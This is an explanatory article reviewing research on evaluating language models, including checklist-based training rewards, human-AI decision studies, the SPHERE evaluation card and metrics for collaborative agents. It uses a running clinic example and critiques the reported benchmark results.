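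The total is the average of the item scores, weighted by importance:

- Answer A: (100 × 96 + 60 × 15 + 100 × 90) / 260 = 75.0
- Answer B: (100 × 4 + 60 × 95 + 100 × 92) / 260 = 58.8

Answer A wins. In actual training, both answers come from the model the researchers want to improve. They keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, then use direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the winner over the loser. The size of the lead does not matter at this stage, and the winner need not be acceptable, as Answer A shows by winning despite breaking the word limit.

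The weights can change which answer wins. If Qwen had given the fasting item a weight of 50, answer B would have won by 71.9 to 70.0, and the model would have learned to prefer a reminder that could ruin the blood test.

### Are checklists better than reward models?

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions fairly well, and compared the checklists with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. They also had Qwen2.5-72B grade whole answers without a checklist.

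| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Same judge, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: prompts with all format rules met, strict scoring | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench: all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard: win rate | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
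| AlpacaEval: win rate | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks, although the gain on IFEval was negligible under strict scoring and 2.3 points under looser scoring. The last column is good evidence that the lists themselves help, because the same judge did much worse without them. The programs explain only part of the benefit, since the checklist method still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

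The title overstates the results, however. Checklists did best on the three benchmarks that count how many requirements an answer meets, which is close to what the training rewards. The other two benchmarks use more general requests and compare answers as a whole. Skywork beat the checklists on both, by more than eight points on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM also beat them. The results also apply mainly to a model that could already follow instructions. When training started from the untuned version of Qwen, checklists did worse on FollowBench than imitating example conversations (51.7 against 55.8).

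On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two answers, the reward models were generally more accurate than the checklists. The gap was widest on safety, where the checklists scored 71.4%, ArmoRM 90.5% and Skywork 93.0%. The researchers say the checklist method is not a substitute for safety training. It also takes a lot of computation, since the grading took about four days on eight high-end chips.

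Qwen2.5-72B wrote the checklists and graded the answers, and nobody who wrote the original instructions checked either. If the model misunderstands an instruction, it may write the wrong checklist item and then reward answers that satisfy it. The researchers read checklists for 50 relatively easy instructions and rated them 82 out of 100 for comprehensiveness. GPT-4o rated a larger set 64.8.

Even a comprehensive list covers only what the instruction implies, because the researchers wanted every item to follow from it. The clinic's instruction doesn't mention patients with diabetes, for whom eight hours without food may be dangerous, so a reminder that ignores them could get full marks on every item.

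## How to evaluate a model together with the people who use it

In many products, a model suggests an answer and a person then accepts, corrects or ignores it. The outcome depends on both, so a developer who tests the model alone, by accuracy or by checklist, may misjudge the product.

### Do explanations help people use AI advice?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied decisions that people make with advice from an AI system. Bansal, the first author, and Wu contributed equally. Earlier studies had found that people decide more accurately when the AI explains its advice. But in nearly all of them, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate.

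A person and an AI working together can do better than either alone only if each makes up for some of the other's mistakes. To leave room for this, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowdworkers either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, where the AI was 84% accurate, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test, where it was 65% accurate. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. People judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they were more than 90% accurate, so they could not get it by copying the AI.

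People were more accurate with the AI's advice on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%. When an explanation of the recommended answer was added, they scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence score alone in any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

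An average can hide these opposite effects. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right and lowers it by five when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, the two effects almost cancel out (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points). If it is right 95% of the time, the same explanation raises average accuracy by 0.7 points, even though it makes people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

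The team also tried "adaptive" explanations, which gave reasons for the second most likely answer as well whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to find the right answer themselves to benefit from doubting the AI.

People's opinions of the system did not match their results. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by an expert rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. Judged by such ratings alone, the explanations would have looked better than the score, even though they did not measurably improve decisions.

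The AI was a 2019-era text classifier. Current models would probably beat most crowdworkers on these tasks, so people would have less to add.

### Answers that are partly right

Bansal and colleagues could measure accuracy because they had removed ambiguous reviews. Wu argued in 2022 that many answers are harder to judge. An answer can be subjectively wrong, suiting one user but not another, or partly right and still useful. Evaluation should therefore account for what the user wants to achieve and how they use the model along the way.

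Wu, Yang and Santy (2023) say in *Designing, Learning from, and Evaluating Human-AI Interactions*, a tutorial for NLP researchers, that professional translators may find a model's suggestion useful even if it is only partly correct. If the model's sentences are clumsy, translators may still use it to look up key words. With chatbots, what the user types affects how the model performs, and a fixed set of test questions can't capture this.

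The tutorial's slides, *Designing, Evaluating, and Learning from Human-AI Interactions*, use a distinction from Mina Lee and colleagues. In traditional evaluation, a third party judges the quality of the output. Interaction-centered evaluation also considers the process and the user's own experience and preferences.

### A card for planning the evaluation

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a form that researchers can use to plan and record such an evaluation. Wu and Diyi Yang of Stanford were the joint last authors. The table answers the form's five questions for an invented writing assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages at a clinic, where nurses edit the drafts before sending them.

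| Question | Main choices | The clinic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What are we evaluating? | The model or the whole system; effectiveness, efficiency or satisfaction | The whole system: medical errors in the replies nurses send, and minutes per reply |
| How? | The system's own abilities or its performance in use; numbers, interviews or both | In use: each nurse answers 20 messages with the assistant and 20 without, then explains in an interview which drafts needed rewriting |
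| Who takes part? | Intended users, experts, a fixed answer key or another model | 40 nurses write the replies, and two doctors mark them without knowing which had AI help |
| When, and for how long? | Seconds; minutes or hours; days or longer | One session of two hours, then six weeks of normal work |
| How do we check the evaluation? | Reliability (are the results consistent?) and validity (do they measure the right thing?) | Both doctors mark the same 100 replies to see how often they agree; half the nurses start with the assistant and half without |

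The clinic counts errors in the replies rather than in the drafts. A stiff draft with correct advice does little harm if a nurse can fix it in 20 seconds, but a friendly draft that gives the wrong fasting time may be worse than no draft, because the nurse may not notice the error. When the clinic fills in the third row, it should also notice that it has not asked any patients whether they understand the replies.

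Ma and colleagues applied the card to 39 papers from 2022 to 2024, 21 from HCI venues and 18 from NLP venues. Each paper presented a system built on a language model. They made three recommendations based on the review.

1. Evaluate systems as people will really use them. Of the HCI papers, 20 measured performance in use, but only 10 of the NLP papers did. Just two of the 39 studied a system in everyday life, one for three days and one for more than six months. Among the 13 NLP papers with user evaluations, three recruited experts in the relevant field.
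2. Check results with several methods. Of the 25 papers that measured use in numbers, eight reported only users' ratings, the kind of evidence that would have misled Bansal's team.
3. Evaluate the evaluation. Only five papers had more than 30 participants, and only one checked whether its survey questions measured the same thing.

There is little evidence that the card improves evaluations. Two researchers whose papers had been reviewed reconsidered their evaluation plans after filling it in, and both added a long-term deployment. Two doctoral students each wrote a plan for reproducing a study from the other's field, then revised it with the card. One added the automated tests and a case study, having overlooked them the first time. But everyone had a second attempt at the same task, which might have helped even without the card. Ma and colleagues also warn that researchers could fill it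 in as a formality.

### Completion and collaboration

The process of use matters more for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as web search. Most agent benchmarks give the agent a task and score the final product. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that these benchmarks don't reflect how people work on complex problems, because people often discover what they want along the way. Wu and David Sontag of MIT supervised the work equally. The paper is also known as *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, and a version appeared in July 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

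In one of the five cases, a data scientist asks an agent to analyze a coffee survey. The agent returns a full report with hundreds of lines of code, so the user misses its wrong assumptions and can't think of useful follow-up questions. In another, a student gets correct homework answers and then does badly on the next test. Both scenarios are illustrative, but the fifth case comes from a mathematics professor, who found that checking an agent's flawed proofs took longer than working without it.

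Similarly, copies of Wu's homepage on other sites describe the users she designs for as "not oracle, and not static," meaning they don't always know the right answer and may change their minds. Her University of Washington page doesn't include this phrase. There, the heading *Real-world AI Evaluation* appears with a different aim, matching general-purpose AI to suitable uses.

Shen and colleagues propose measuring "collaborative effort scaling," which is how much more a person and an agent achieve together as the person puts in more effort. Effort includes understanding the agent's work as well as answering its questions. A good agent should make added effort worthwhile and keep the user from giving up too early.

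Suppose an agent's travel plan scores 50 in its first draft, stays at 50 for two more rounds, rises to 65 and ends at 60. The proposed measures would be:

- Overall utility, the best score reached: 65
- Refinement gain, the best score minus the first draft's: 65 − 50 = 15
- Usability drop, for a user who quits after two rounds without progress: 50 − 60 = −10

The researchers then average each measure over many tasks. They tried this on travel planning, with GPT-4o playing a user whose preferences the agent had to find out. Each conversation could last up to 30 rounds, and they used the number of rounds as a proxy for effort. A language model checked whether the plans made sense and met the user's constraints. They tested two versions of each agent, one with an extra planning step for deciding when to involve the user.

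| Agent | Working alone | First draft with user | Final plan | Best plan at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extra planning | 61.7 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extra planning | 57.2 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o, extra planning | 51.8 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 54.4 |
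| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, extra planning | 48.2 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 53.9 |

Shen and colleagues write in one place that user effort often brought little or no improvement over the agent working alone, and in another that collaboration "consistently outperforms fully autonomous baselines." Their numbers fit the first statement better. The final plan was worse than the agent's solo plan in three of the eight rows and less than two points better in another two.

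The refinement gain also makes the agents look better than they were. It uses the best plan from any round, so it can't be negative, but a real user may not know which version was best. In five of the eight rows, the final plan scored slightly lower than the first draft.

The usability drop is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4's best plans were equally good with and without the extra planning step, but impatient users who quit would have lost 35% of the final score with the step and 21% without it. Testing only the finished plans would have missed this difference.

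The simulated user had its preferences from the start, so the experiment can't show how agents cope with people who change their minds, which is central to the argument. The number of rounds also doesn't measure how hard it is to understand a long report. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one kind of task and no real people. *Kolab* (2026), a newer benchmark, starts from the workflows of professionals, such as an architect, who use AI agents, and tests whether models can recognize their own place in such a workflow.

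### Teaching the approach

Wu has promoted this kind of evaluation largely by teaching other researchers. After the 2023 tutorial, she gave another in 2024, *Human-AI Interaction in the Age of LLMs*, with Yang and Marti Hearst. In July 2025, Wu, Yang and Chang (2025) held a tutorial in Vienna on human-AI collaboration, where Wu was scheduled to cover what makes a collaboration good. She also co-organized the 2025 workshop on bridging HCI and NLP, and the ACL Anthology's page *Sherry Tongshuang Wu* lists her as one of the nine editors of the workshop's proceedings.

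Her appearances for wider audiences are less about evaluation methods. Her 2025 SXSW session with Carnegie Mellon colleague Maarten Sap, *How To Be a Smarter AI User*, was described as offering advice on AI's biases, its limited social intelligence and the danger of relying on it too much. In their notes on the February 2026 podcast episode, the hosts of Augmented Mind write that AI must work for people with "incomplete knowledge, messy workflows, and changing needs." They add that better results often come from how a system is structured and presented, not just from a better model. These are the hosts' summaries, not quotations from Wu.

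### Can user studies keep up?

Studies with people can be expensive, slow and hard to repeat. Wu and her co-presenters conceded in the 2023 tutorial that arbitrary choices, such as the wording of a survey question, easily sway the results.

Short studies can be inexpensive. Bansal and colleagues paid their review judges an average of $3.35 for 13 minutes, or about $335 for each group of 100. One study in the SPHERE review paid 12 professional journalists $30 each for sessions of up to an hour. But these sums leave out the researchers' time, and small studies can miss important differences. Given how much individual scores varied in the beer study, 100 people per group gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two percentage points. With 15 per group, the difference would have to be about six points for the same chance of detection. Groups of 15 might be enough to show that AI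 advice helps, but not to choose between two good ways of presenting it.

Long deployments cost more, and participants drop out. But a two-hour session can't show whether nurses become careless after a month of mostly correct drafts, or stop using the assistant once the novelty wears off.

Models may also change before the results appear. The newest model in the October 2025 version of Shen's study dated from May of that year, and a six-month deployment could easily outlast the model it was meant to test. Scores for particular models go out of date fastest, while a finding about people, such as their tendency to accept wrong advice when it comes with an explanation, may last longer. Even that finding needs new tests, because models' explanations now come as fluent paragraphs instead of highlighted words. Researchers can save time by reusing tasks and questions with each new model if they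 recorded them properly.

Better benchmarks could reduce how many user studies developers need. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper with Wu among its 26 authors, has this aim. According to Microsoft's page on the paper's method, *ADeLe*, the method describes tasks and models by the same set of capabilities, including reasoning and domain knowledge. Each question gets a demand level for each capability, and each model gets a matching ability level. According to the 2025 preprint of *General Scales*, a program called an assessor can use the demand levels to predict whether a model will succeed on a question it has not seen, even one from a new benchmark.

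Suppose the clinic's model is reliable on questions that need medical knowledge up to level 3, and a patient asks about a drug interaction that needs level 5. The system could predict a poor draft and leave the reply to the nurse. Predicting individual failures and giving a reason for them addresses much of Wu's complaint about average scores. But the system doesn't predict whether the nurse will notice when a draft is wrong or how long she will spend correcting it. The adaptive explanations in Bansal's study also warned people about doubtful answers, but that was not enough to improve their decisions.

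Two models could also have the same average benchmark score but differ widely when the clinic's doctors graded their replies to real messages. That result would support testing models on real tasks, but it would not test Wu's methods, because the grades would measure the quality of the replies and not how much effort a nurse would need to get a good one from either model.

Developers can save money by using models as substitutes for users or judges, but Ma and colleagues note concerns that model judges prefer the output of certain models. They recommend first checking that the substitutes' verdicts match real people's.
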